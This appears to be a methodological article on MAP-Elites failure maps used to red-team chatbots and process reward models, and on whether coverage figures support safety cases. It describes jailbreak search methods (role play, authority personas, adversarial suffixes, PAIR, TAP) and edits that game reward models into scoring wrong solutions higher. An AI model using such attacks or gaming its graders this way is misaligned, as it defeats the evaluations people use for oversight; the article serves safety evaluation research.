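# What coverage of a failure map can and cannot justify in a safety argument

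## Failure maps and safety arguments

A failure map is a grid in which each cell represents a type of input or behaviour and records the worst result that a search found for that type. On a map of a chatbot, one axis might run from blunt to heavily disguised requests, and each cell would hold the prompt of its type that produced the most harmful answer. Researchers make such maps with quality-diversity search, a family of algorithms that look for many different high-scoring solutions instead of a single best one. In this search, a high score means a severe failure.

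A published failure map usually comes with a coverage figure, the share of the grid that the search filled. Readers can easily mistake a figure such as 72% for a grade, and it can then end up in a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Whether it belongs there depends on what the developer wants to conclude from it and how the map was made.

### How the search fills the grid

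The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015) first described it in full in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, with design problems in mind. An ordinary optimiser searching for a fast robot returns a single robot, whereas MAP-Elites returns the fastest it finds for each combination of height and weight it reaches, such as tall and heavy or tall and light.

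To use it for failure search, a tester starts with some choices. The tester picks the axes and cuts each one into intervals, which fixes the cells. The tester also needs a descriptor, the function that assigns a test to a cell, and a judge, the model, rule or person that decides whether an output is a failure and how severe it is. The search then runs as follows:

1. Run a batch of starting tests and put each in its cell, keeping only the most severe result per cell.
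2. Pick one of the stored tests at random and mutate it, for instance by rewording a prompt.
3. Run the new test on the system.
4. Have the judge score the result and the descriptor find the cell.
5. If that cell is empty, or if the new test beats the one already there, store the new test. Otherwise throw it away.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The grid's stored contents are called the archive, and the test currently stored in a cell is called its elite. The method has barely changed in more than a decade. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives the same loop and notes that most variants differ only in how they produce the new candidate.

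Part of the appeal is that a mutated test from one cell may become the best test in another, so a mediocre find can lead to a severe one elsewhere. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of a few elites in an early experiment with small neural networks, the lineages passed through many regions of the map. In the same experiment, MAP-Elites found better networks than a conventional evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance.

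Two numbers usually summarise the finished archive. For a grid of n cells, where Q₁ to Qₙ are the scores of the elites and an empty cell scores 0:

coverage = filled cells ÷ n

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Coverage doesn't measure how good the elites are, and the QD-score combines their quality with their number. In an experiment by Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), reported in *Quality Diversity*, simulated robots drove through a maze, and the grid sorted them into 1,024 cells by the directions they faced along the way. A perfect archive would have had a QD-score of 1,024,000. On the easiest maze, most of the twenty runs of plain MAP-Elites scored 950,000 or more, but three finished at 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, although every cell in them was full. Many of those cells held robots that had spent the whole trial driving around inside a dead end. In a failure search, a completely filled grid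 can likewise hold mild failures in cells where much worse ones exist.

An empty cell is also ambiguous. Mouret and Clune note that either nothing that fits the cell exists (physics may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight) or the search missed what does. They therefore measured coverage as a fraction of the cells that can be filled. Testers rarely know how many cells those are, and later work, such as *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, tends to divide by all the cells in the grid.

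The method also treats every part of the grid as equally important, an assumption that Pugh and his co-authors state. This assumption suits a designer who wants a wide choice of robots. In a failure map, it means that a type of prompt users send every minute counts as much as one nobody will ever send.

### From robots to language models

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) used MAP-Elites to generate test situations in which a person and a robot share control. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. Its archive was a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning or self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings. One language model (the mutator) rewrote stored prompts, the target model answered them, and a third model acted as judge.

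Samvelyan and colleagues changed the basic loop in ways that affect what the map means. Their software chose the destination cell before the mutation and instructed the mutator to write a prompt for it. This avoided the need for a classifier, which might have sorted prompts wrongly, but it means that a prompt's place on the map records an instruction that the mutator may not have followed correctly. The judge compared the target's answer to the new prompt with its answer to the cell's elite and picked the more unsafe of the two, instead of scoring each answer. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons partly because once prompts reach the maximum score on a numerical scale, no new prompt can beat them and the archive stops improving.

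After 2,000 iterations, roughly 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew unsafe answers from Meta's Llama 2-chat 7B and from its Llama 3-Instruct 8B. GPT-4 judged which answers were unsafe. In a check on 100 prompts and responses, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 81% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 83% of the time. Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that the technique helped to evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models.

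These archives were full of failures, as their makers wanted. The archives served as lists of problems to fix and as training data for fixing them, and nobody needed the grid to show that a model was safe.

### What a safety case contains

Safety cases come from an older, separate tradition. British nuclear regulation formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries from car making to healthcare have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the definition in a British defence standard, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a chatbot that helps with homework therefore does not carry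 over to the same model running a laboratory.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains how Assurance 2.0, one current framework, defines the parts of an assurance case. A claim asserts a property of something, such as "the train is safe". Evidence is an artefact that establishes a trustworthy fact, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that leads from the facts to the claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a case for a small drone. The claim is that the drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, and the defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear higher up.

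*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters into three kinds by what they attack. If a developer claims that a chatbot never gives dangerous instructions and cites a failure map in which no cell contains any, a rebutting defeater would attack the claim itself, for example by showing that a user has just obtained dangerous instructions from the chatbot. An undermining defeater would attack the evidence, perhaps because the judge overlooks dangerous answers that use dry technical language. An undercutting defeater would attack the inference from the map to the claim, which may fail even if the map is accurate. Most problems with coverage figures are of this last kind, so more careful measurement cannot remove them.

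The step from evidence to a safety claim is easy to overlook when people leave out the argument for it. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case template for frontier AI in which evidence is offered, without an argument, for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. They object more broadly to calling a system safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at deployment. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only one step among many.

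When a team tries and fails to break a system, AISI calls the result negative evidence and accepts it only with positive arguments that the search was reliable, such as that the team had the skill and incentive to succeed. A quality-diversity search has no incentives, but anyone relying on one still has to show that the search, with its particular mutations and judge, would have found the failures if they existed.

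### A map with no failures in it

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) includes a map that is a clear example of the problem. The researchers ran MAP-Elites against several language models, including an August 2025 version of GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The map is used here to illustrate a kind of inference and doesn't show how current models behave.

The grid has 625 cells, in 25 rows and 25 columns. One axis is query indirection, from a direct request at 0 to a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one at 1. The other is authority framing, from no claim of authority at 0 to a strong administrator or expert persona at 1. The search started from 100 seed prompts spread over the types of harm and had a budget of 15,000 queries. Half of the mutations pushed a prompt along one of the two axes. The rest paraphrased it, swapped names or nouns, added an adversarial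 suffix, or blended it with another prompt.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged every answer on ten categories of harm, including violence, malware, fraud and privacy violations. Each judge gave a verdict of safe or unsafe and a confidence score, and the study weighted the two equally. The severity of an answer, which the study calls Alignment Deviation, is its highest result in any category, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores above 0.5 counts as a failure.

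On GPT-5-Mini, the search filled 452 cells, or 72.32% of the grid, and left 173 empty. The elites averaged 0.47 and the worst reached 0.50, so no filled cell crossed the threshold. This is called a clean map. Two rival attack methods and a random search, each with the same budget, also found nothing above 0.50. Munshi and colleagues call the result the ideal outcome from a safety perspective, a behavioural space that is "well-covered but uniformly safe".

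The even ceiling at 0.50 may be a product of the scoring rule rather than a measured limit on harm. If the study took a plain average of verdicts and confidence scores, an answer that neither judge called unsafe could not score above 0.5, however high the confidence scores were. The ceiling would then mean that the judges never voted "unsafe" on a stored answer, which would still be a good result for the model.

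Besides being the target, GPT-5-Mini also scored each prompt on the two axes, which determined the prompt's cell, and wrote the mutations. With GPT-5-Mini in those same two supporting roles, the search found failures in 370 cells on Llama-3-8B, so the setup can find failures where they are plentiful, but this result doesn't show whether it can find scarce ones.

Coverage and QD-score do little to settle a safety argument. The study's abstract gives the highest coverage as 63%, the figure for Llama-3-8B, but the results table lists 72.32%. The text describes GPT-5-Mini's QD-score as the lowest of the three main models, but in the table it is 213.2, well above GPT-OSS-20B's 165.8. GPT-OSS-20B had failures in 146 cells, but GPT-5-Mini can still score higher because the QD-score is a sum over filled cells, and many middling scores can add up to more than a smaller number of severe ones.

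### Five things the map might be cited for

A developer with this map could make any of the following claims in a safety case. The claims sound alike, and a sentence such as "testing covered 72% of the behaviour space and found no failures" can suggest all of them at once.

1. Failures exist, or they do not. A failing cell comes with a prompt that anyone can run again. This map has no failing cells, so here the claim would have to be the negative one, that GPT-5-Mini has no failures above 0.5 to find.

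2. Testing was thorough. This is a claim about the testers' work, and the 15,000 queries and 452 filled cells speak to it directly. So do the 173 empty cells, whichever of Mouret and Clune's two reasons explains them.

3. The worst failure is bounded. No prompt at all, including the ones nobody tried, would score above 0.5 or some other stated limit. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, describe a tempting version of this for maps that testers use to repair a system: fix the failures in 90% of the cells, and the worst one left should be only a tenth as bad. They reject it.

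4. Failures are rare. Rarity is a matter of probability, so the claim needs an operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs that the system meets in use. The search picked its prompts by mutating earlier ones that had scored well, which is not how users choose what to type.

5. Nothing important lies outside the map. Munshi and colleagues tested single prompts in text and sorted them by indirection and authority. A failure that needs a long conversation to develop has no cell on this grid, and filling the other 173 would not give it one.

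## What it means for a cell to be covered

Munshi and colleagues report 72.32% coverage for GPT-5-Mini, which means that 452 of the 625 cells had a prompt in them at the end of the search. A reader of a safety case could mistake this figure for the share of the grid that is safe, which nobody has shown, or, knowing that the search was looking for failures, for the share where it found them, although it found none.

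### Visited, failing and certified cells

Shihab and Afrin separate these readings by defining three kinds of coverage. They work on process reward models, which score each step of another model's reasoning. A failure in their study is an edit that makes a correct solution wrong and yet raises its score, but the definitions fit any failure map. For a grid of M cells:

visited coverage = V ÷ M

failure coverage = C ÷ M

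certified coverage = R ÷ M

V is the number of cells in which the search has scored at least one valid test, whatever the result. C is the number of cells whose elite is a failure above a stated threshold. R is the number of cells for which someone has established that no test, tried or untried, can score above a stated severity level.

Suppose a tester maps a chatbot's failures by topic and by the form of the request. The tester scores severity from 0 to 1, counts anything above 0.5 as a failure, and puts a dash in any cell with no tests. The chatbot's software rejects every message with an attachment before it reaches the model.

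| | Plain request | Role play | Misspelled | With attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Weapons | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | – |
| Self-harm | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | – |

The search scored tests in 8 of the 12 cells, so visited coverage is 67%. Two of those cells hold failures, so failure coverage is 17%. Nobody tested the three cells in the attachment column, but the software guarantees that nothing in them can do harm, so certified coverage is 25%. The tester knows nothing about the remaining cell, misspelled requests on self-harm. The other six tested cells have no known failure and no guarantee, and the same is true of all 452 filled cells on the GPT-5-Mini map.

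A developer wants certified coverage to be high and failure coverage to be low. High visited coverage reflects well on the search, but taken alone it is neither good nor bad news about the chatbot. The main results of Munshi and colleagues look like this when sorted by the three definitions:

| Model | Visited coverage | Failure coverage | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.04% | 59.20% | 0% |
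| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.32% | 23.36% | 0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72.32% | 0% | 0% |

Llama-3-8B and GPT-5-Mini differ by 9 points in visited coverage and 59 points in failure coverage. The last column contains zeros because the study wasn't designed to establish upper bounds.

A cell is hard to certify when certification depends on the model itself behaving well. After a developer trains the model on a failure from a cell, Shihab and Afrin count the cell as repaired only if a search restarted from new seeds cannot exceed the stated level within a fixed budget. They acknowledge that this test only approximates the true upper bound that their theorems about certified cells require.

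### Why a cell is empty

A cell can be empty because no test that fits it exists, because the search never produced one, or because the search produced one and discarded it.

Impossible cells occur in practical problems as well as in robot design. *Optimisation and Illumination of a Real-world Workforce Scheduling and Routing Application* (2018) used MAP-Elites to plan staff visits, and some cells may have stayed empty because no workable schedule had the characteristics that define them. On a map of prompts, a cell for five-word prompts that set up an elaborate fictional world may also be impossible to fill.

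Coverage should be measured as the share of possible cells that a search fills, so impossible cells don't belong in the denominator. If 20 cells out of 100 are impossible and the search fills 60, it has covered 75% of the possible cells. Mouret and Clune didn't know how many cells were possible, so they divided by the number that had been filled by any run of any method in their experiments. That count can miss possible cells, which overstates every method's coverage, and it can change when someone adds another search to the comparison. Dividing by all the cells understates coverage if some are impossible.

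Cells that the search missed should stay in the denominator, where they lower the measured coverage. On the grid of Munshi and colleagues, many empty cells had been missed in this way or had lost their tests. A prompt's position on the grid depends on the prompt alone, and GPT-5-Mini did the scoring whichever model was the target. A cell that some prompt filled in one experiment is therefore possible in all of them. The search filled 452 cells with GPT-5-Mini as the target and 227 with GPT-OSS-20B, so at least 225 of the 398 empty cells on the GPT-OSS-20B map were possible. The testers could have tried those cells by replaying prompts from the GPT-5-Mini map.

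The GPT-OSS-20B map may also be sparse because the software discarded low-scoring tests. The study's settings include an "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05, which suggests that the software didn't store a test that scored below 0.05, even if its cell was empty. The random search results also suggest that something about the target's answers decided whether a cell counted as filled. That search ignores the answers when it generates prompts, so it should fill about as many cells on one model as on another, but it filled 33 on Llama-3-8B, 31 on GPT-5-Mini and 5 on GPT-OSS-20B.

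If the software did throw away low scores, some of the empty cells were among the safest on the map. They belong in the numerator of visited coverage as well as the denominator, because Shihab and Afrin count a cell as visited once the search has scored one valid test there. The true visited coverage would be higher than the published figure, and the true average severity would be lower. A tester can avoid the problem by logging every scored test separately from the archive.

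A cell is still unvisited if every test attempted in it was invalid and thrown away. Shihab and Afrin, for example, treated an edit to a solution as a failed attempt when their software could not find a final answer in the edited version.

### When a filled cell looks safe

The true severity of a cell is the highest severity of any test that belongs in it. The elite is one such test, so

true severity of the cell ≥ severity of its elite

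and the search supplies no limit in the other direction. An elite at 0.3 establishes that the worst case in the cell is 0.3 or more.

The gap between the worst failure found in a cell and the worst that exists there depends partly on how many prompts were tried there. On the GPT-5-Mini map, 15,000 queries over 452 filled cells average about 33 per cell. The axes record only indirection and authority, so each cell mixes all ten categories of harm, from malware to privacy violations. If the prompts were spread evenly, each category got about three tries per cell. A cell that received thirty harmless prompts about fraud and none about malware would look the same on the map.

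**Random answers.** Munshi and colleagues ran their targets at a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt can draw different answers, but the search loop scores each new prompt only once. If every prompt in a cell draws a harmful answer one time in a hundred, the chance that 33 tests all come back harmless is 0.99³³, or about 72%. Most such cells would appear harmless, although a user who kept asking would eventually get a harmful answer.

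Randomness can also make a cell look worse than it is. MAP-Elites keeps the highest score and never checks it again. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, point out that a poor solution with one lucky score can stay in the grid permanently because no later solution beats that score. In a failure search, if a prompt that draws a terrible answer one time in two hundred happens to do so when tested, it can replace a prompt that draws a slightly milder harmful answer every time. The terrible answer did occur, so it is a real failure, but the developer no longer sees the prompt that more urgently needs a fix.

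Robotics researchers call an archive full of lucky scores illusory and have a standard way to correct it. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) ran each elite another 512 times, took the median score and position, and placed the results in an empty grid. They computed coverage and the QD-score from the corrected archive. On four simulated robot tasks, plain MAP-Elites lost a larger share of its QD-score in the correction than the methods designed for noise. On three of the four, it did worse than a version that tried random solutions. Flageat and Cully attribute this to MAP-Elites repeatedly testing near-copies of good solutions until one scores well by luck.

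Correcting the GPT-5-Mini map in this way would take about 231,000 queries, fifteen times the budget of the original search. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer queries and spends a quarter of each round's evaluations on retesting stored elites. The median is a poor choice for failure maps, though, because a prompt that draws a harmful answer 30% of the time has a harmless median. A tester would do better to record the share of harmful answers.

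A test can also be recorded in the wrong cell. Flageat, Huber and colleagues imagine a sensor that mistakes a robot walking on four legs for one walking on three. If the robot is fast, it replaces those that really walk on three legs, and the finished archive contains none of them. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, therefore assign a solution to the cell that contains its average position over many evaluations.

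Each cell in Munshi and colleagues' grid is 0.04 wide on either axis, and a language model assigns the scores that determine a prompt's position. An error of 0.04 in one score moves a prompt to a neighbouring cell. Flageat and Cully note that MAP-Elites tends to favour solutions whose measured position varies a lot, since these easily spread into several cells. A family of similar prompts might therefore fill many neighbouring cells of a failure map and raise its coverage without adding variety.

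Judges make mistakes in both directions. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, estimated from 50 responses that a simple judge misclassified about 12%, mostly by scoring ambiguous answers as refusals, which makes cells look safer than they are. False alarms make cells look less safe, and they become more likely to affect a cell as tests accumulate because the archive keeps the worst score. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a harmless cell with 33 tests has a 28% chance of ending up with a false failure.

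False alarms are easy to find, because a person only has to reread the stored answers in the failing cells. Missed harm is harder to find, because a harmful answer may have received a low score and been discarded in favor of a harmless one. Someone would have to check everything the search discarded. Munshi and colleagues name human validation of their two judges as a next step.

A judge can also fail completely. Shihab and Afrin tried to test a reward model called Skywork-o1, but their software couldn't read its scores and returned zero every time. The run produced no failures, 0% failure coverage and a maximum severity of 0, which is the result a perfect model would give. They excluded the run from their findings. Anyone with a clean map should check that the judge can flag something, as the judges used for the GPT-5-Mini map did on Llama-3-8B.

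### The threshold

The GPT-5-Mini map has no failures at a threshold of 0.5, but its 452 elites average 0.47. Their scores total 213.2, which is 12.8 less than if every elite had scored 0.50. Each cell at 0.4 or below accounts for at least 0.1 of that shortfall, so there can be at most 128 such cells, and at least 324 must lie above 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would therefore raise failure coverage from 0% to at least 51.8% without any change in the model's answers.

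This doesn't make GPT-5-Mini dangerous. If the ceiling at 0.50 comes from the scoring rule, a result in the high 0.4s may come from two judges who were confident that the answer was safe. In that case 0.5 is a sensible threshold, but 0.47 doesn't mean "almost harmful", and the map's average severity means very little. A developer who cites the map would have to explain what the scores measure before anyone could tell whether the threshold is reasonable.

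Shihab and Afrin ran into a more extreme case when they set their threshold at zero, so that any rise in the score of a wrong solution counted as a failure. A reward model from the RLHFlow project had failures in all 25 cells of their grid, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had them in 10, so failure coverage was 100% for RLHFlow and 40% for Qwen. RLHFlow looked far worse, but its largest rise was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen's was 0.294. With a threshold of 0.01, RLHFlow's failure coverage would drop to 0%.

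For Qwen, the share of maths problems with at least one failure fell from 17% at a threshold of zero to 3% at 0.2. Shihab and Afrin recommend reporting results at several thresholds, along with the size of the largest failure. Doing so would have made the difference between the two models obvious.

### The number of cells

Munshi and colleagues could have cut each axis into 5 intervals instead of 25. Each of the 25 large cells would then contain 25 of the current small ones. Since only 173 small cells are empty, at most 6 large ones could be, so the same prompts would give a coverage of at least 76%, and perhaps 100%. With 200 intervals per axis, the map would have 40,000 cells, and the run's 15,100 prompts, including seeds, could have filled at most 38% of them.

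Merging cells in equal groups can raise visited coverage but never lower it, because one test is enough to fill the merged cell. The same goes for failure coverage. Certified coverage can only fall or stay the same, since an upper bound for a large cell has to hold in every part of it. A developer can therefore get an impressive visited figure by using a coarse grid, but the cells are then so broad that a single test provides little information about the rest of the cell.

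Mitra's grid shows how much a single axis can change coverage. It sorts prompts by six attack strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six ranges of length, which makes 216 cells. The search filled 36 of them, or 16.7%. Without the length axis the grid would have 36 cells, and since Mitra reports at least ten combinations of strategy and encoding per model, coverage would be between 28% and 100%. Many of the 216 cells may have been impossible to fill, because Mitra used the same placeholder request throughout, so a prompt's length depended largely on its strategy and encoding.

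*Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance* (2018) tested its robots at three map resolutions and averaged the score over all cells, counting empty ones as zero. This keeps the QD-score from growing just because the grid has more cells. The average still depends on the grid through coverage, since it equals coverage multiplied by the mean score of the filled cells. Coverage figures from two studies are comparable only if the studies use the same grid.

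### The search method

Even on the same grid, with the same model and budget, coverage depends on the search. Munshi and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with two established attack methods. In PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting an attack prompt in response to the target's replies. TAP does something similar along a branching tree and drops the weak branches. Neither method tries to fill a grid, so the researchers sorted their prompts into cells afterwards. These are the results on GPT-OSS-20B:

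| Search | Cells filled | Share of grid | Failing cells | Failing share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | 0.80% | 3 | 60% |
| TAP | 160 | 25.60% | 68 | 43% |
| MAP-Elites | 227 | 36.32% | 146 | 64% |
| PAIR | 395 | 63.20% | 73 | 18% |

PAIR filled far more of the grid than MAP-Elites but found half as many failing cells. A developer who had run only PAIR could have reported a test that seemed more thorough and made the model look safer. At least 73 cells in which MAP-Elites found failures were either empty or apparently safe on PAIR's map. If the 0.05 rule applied only to MAP-Elites, discarded tests may explain part of the gap in coverage, but they would not explain the gap in failures.

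Two methods can cover similar shares of the grid and find different numbers of failing cells. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR filled 61.44% of the grid and MAP-Elites 63.04%, but PAIR found 291 failing cells and MAP-Elites 370.

MAP-Elites doesn't always reach the highest failure coverage. On Shihab and Afrin's small grid, with 45 evaluations per maths problem, it reached 40%. Random edits and trying every cell in turn both reached 48%, while a search for the single worst failure reached 12%. All four methods were used against the same reward model, so failure coverage depends partly on the method of attack.

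Coverage also varies by chance from run to run. Munshi and colleagues ran their search three times on each of five further models, with a smaller budget of 3,000 queries. Coverage averaged 24.3% on Llama 4 Maverick and 23.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the standard deviations were 15.0 and 0.7 points respectively. Coverage from a single run could therefore be close to typical for one model and far from it for another.

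Testers can also pool several runs. *DEI* (2026) split a search among four nodes, each with a quarter of the budget, and reported the coverage of the merged archive, which kept the best entry for each cell. A merged archive covers at least as many cells as the fullest archive in it. Merging the PAIR and MAP-Elites maps of GPT-OSS-20B would fill at least 63.20% of the grid and show at least 146 failing cells, while neither search reached both figures alone.

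## What found failures establish

The failing cells are the most reliable part of a failure map. If rerunning the test stored in a failing cell reproduces the failure even once, the claim that the system never fails in that way is false. This is true no matter how little of the grid the search filled or how poorly the axes were chosen. The GPT-5-Mini map has no failing cells, so this kind of evidence has to come from other maps.

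### When a failure counts

A failure refutes a safety claim only if the test was fair. A program that reads handwritten digits assigns a digit to any image, even a scribble, so misreading a scribble shouldn't count against it. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes DeepJanus, a search tool that looks for pairs of very similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and the other wrongly. Riccio and Tonella ran it on a digit classifier with 99.11% accuracy and showed 90 of the misread images to people on a crowdsourcing platform, one person per image. In 69 cases the person still saw the intended digit. The other 21 images are doubtful as failures, since the person didn't see the intended digit either.

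For a simulated self-driving car, Riccio and Tonella used a highway design guideline instead of human raters to judge whether roads were realistic. At the car's speed of 15 mph, the guideline recommends a minimum bend radius of 47 feet. Nearly all the roads on which their well-trained car left its lane were unrealistic by this standard.

The judge must also have labelled the failure correctly. Mitra's simple judge, which looked for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", never mistook a refusal for compliance in the hand-checked sample, so the failures it reported are more trustworthy than the refusals. But every prompt used the same placeholder request, "Tell me how to do something harmful". Compliance with it shows that a disguise got past the model's defences, but it doesn't show that the model would have supplied dangerous instructions.

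### Forty-four failures, perhaps one weakness

Shihab and Afrin avoided most of these problems by working on maths, where software can check the answer. They tested process reward models, which score a solution step by step. Developers use these scores to choose between solutions or to train other models, and can combine them into a single score for a whole solution by taking the mean or the minimum.

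They sampled 120 solutions to grade-school word problems and attacked the 107 whose answers passed an exact-match check. Their grid had 25 cells, for five kinds of edit at five strengths. The edits did the following:

- state a wrong conclusion confidently
- add steps that appear to check the work
- wrap the wrong result in formal mathematical language
- change the final number to a nearby one
- repeat the wrong answer several times

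Each solution got 5 starting edits and 40 mutations, and a failure was an edit that made the answer wrong but raised the score.

With mean scoring, the search found 44 failures in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The score rose by 0.087 on average and by 0.294 at most. Several edits of one solution can succeed, and the 44 failures came from only 18 of the 107 problems. With minimum scoring, the search found one failure.

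Some algebra explains the difference. Suppose a solution has k steps with a mean score of r, and an edit appends m steps with a mean score of u. Then:

new mean = (k × r + m × u) ÷ (k + m)

change in mean = (m ÷ (k + m)) × (u − r)

Adding steps raises the mean score whenever the new steps score higher on average than the existing ones. Suppose a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, for a mean of 0.8. An attacker changes the final answer to a wrong one, which lowers the last step's score to 0.3 and the mean to 0.7. The attacker then adds six harmless-looking checking steps that score 0.95 each, which raises the mean to 0.85, higher than the correct solution's. The minimum stays at 0.3 because adding steps cannot raise the lowest score.

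Minimum scoring is still open to attacks that rewrite or remove the lowest-scoring step. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, Shihab and Afrin found 19 failures with minimum scoring and 41 with mean scoring. The largest rise was only 0.020 with minimum scoring, compared with 0.232 with mean scoring.

The 44 failures occupied ten cells. Each kind of edit has only five cells, so at least two kinds must have succeeded. Shihab and Afrin's control experiment suggests that these kinds exploited the same weakness, though a developer reading the map might count at least two. The experiment replaced the deceptive edits with five mechanical ones. Three corrupted the working by changing a number in the middle, dropping a step or swapping the numbers in a calculation. Two padded the solution with empty filler or a restatement of the goal. All five also added 2 to the last number to make the answer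 wrong. With mean scoring, the search found 47 failures, all from padding, so the deceptive wording had not been necessary to produce failures.

Failures in distant cells of the map show that a system fails in more than one kind of situation. They show more than one weakness only if they have different causes, and establishing that takes a control experiment that removes one suspected cause and keeps another.

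### Where to repair

An elite shows that its cell contains at least one failure. A developer deciding what to fix also wants to know whether failures are common there, but an archive that keeps only one test per cell discards that information.

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) used MAP-Elites to test a digit classifier and a simulated self-driving car, and recorded the share of generated inputs in each cell that failed. It highlighted a cell only if that share was above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 65%, so that a cell with two tests and two failures would not stand out. The digit maps showed that the classifier was very likely to fail on thin, left-leaning fives, and on bold fives that looked like a six or a nine because part of the stroke closed into a circle. These failure rates are for inputs that the search generated, and the classifier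 could fail far less often on real handwriting.

Such a map is useful only if its axes measure the properties they are named after. Zohdinasab and colleagues had people rate 630 digits by eye and compared the ratings with candidate measurements. The number of light pixels correlated fairly well with perceived boldness (0.67). Their best measure of smoothness had a correlation of 0.05, so they dropped that axis.

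On the driving maps, no region defined by the number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest bend had a high failure rate. Axes based on the car's behaviour did reveal such regions, including one where the car stayed close to the edge of its lane and its steering varied a lot. But a failure in this study meant leaving the lane, so a car near the edge was already close to failing, and the developer would still have to find out why it was there.

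### Repair and re-attack

Shihab and Afrin then fine-tuned the Qwen model to give the failing edits lower scores. After a first, simple repair, a new search found one failure, with a rise of 0.0012, where the original search had found 44. On MATH-500, the number fell from 41 to zero. These searches were not matched problem by problem, so they also ran a stricter test with outcome measures fixed in advance.

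Of the 107 problems, 53 were used for repair and 54 for evaluation. A search on the first group found 20 failures to train on. New searches with the same budget were run on the second group before and after the repair, which was repeated with three random seeds. Before the repair, the searches found failures on 8 of the 54 problems. Afterwards, they found failures on 2, 3 or 4, depending on the seed. The largest rise was 0.333 before the repair and between 0.177 and 0.212 after it.

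The repair therefore worked, but less completely than the first comparison suggested, and the worst remaining failure was still more than half as large as before. The second search of the unrepaired model had found a failure of 0.333, larger than the maximum of 0.294 that the original search reported, apparently on a pool that included these same problems.

After the repair, the chance that the model ranked a correct solution above a corrupted one rose from 88.4% to between 91.5% and 93.5%. But its scores became less accurate estimates of whether a solution was correct, because they rose for good and bad solutions alike.

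All 20 training failures came from the edit that adds checking steps. The test shows that the repair works on new problems, but it can't show whether the repair works against new kinds of attack. Shihab and Afrin tried a different wording of the edits, but that wording had rarely caused failures even in the original model, so there was little to repair.

They also checked whether the archive was a good source of training data by repeating the repair with failures from random edits, from trying every cell in turn, and from only the strongest attacks. As a further control, they trained on correct solutions alone.

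| Training data | Problems with a failure, out of 54 | Mean rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | 8 | 0.0212 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 2 to 4 | 0.0060–0.0092 |
| Random edits | 2 | 0.0043–0.0048 |
| Every cell in turn | 2 | 0.0042–0.0048 |
| Strongest attacks only | 2 | 0.0048–0.0053 |
| Correct solutions only | 8 | 0.0212 |

The archive did no better than the other sources of failures, and slightly worse on these figures. Training on failures helped regardless of their source.

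### Comparing versions

Munshi and colleagues recommend failure maps for regression tests, which check whether a new version of a model is safer than the last. The comparison needs the same grid, judge, threshold, search method and budget for both versions, and several runs of each, because results can vary widely between runs. In their three runs per model, the search found failures in an average of 95 cells on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with standard deviations below 2, so the small difference is probably real. The averages for Mistral Large 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 were much further apart, at 146 and 71, but the standard deviations were 77 and 37, so three runs are too few to distinguish those two models.

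Results can be ambiguous even under a fixed protocol. Munshi and colleagues mapped Llama-3-8B again with a defence that rewrote prompts before they reached the model. The share of filled cells that held failures fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%, but the number of failing cells fell from 370 to about 107, so the defence looks nearly useless by the first measure and very effective by the second.

The two figures disagree because the second search filled only about 117 cells. Of the 370 cells that had failed before, 101 failed again, at most 10 held a milder result, and at least 259 were empty. The defence may have made the answers in those empty cells so harmless that the software discarded them, or the search may no longer have reached those cells. The developers could find out more by running the 370 stored prompts against the defended model and then searching the empty cells again.

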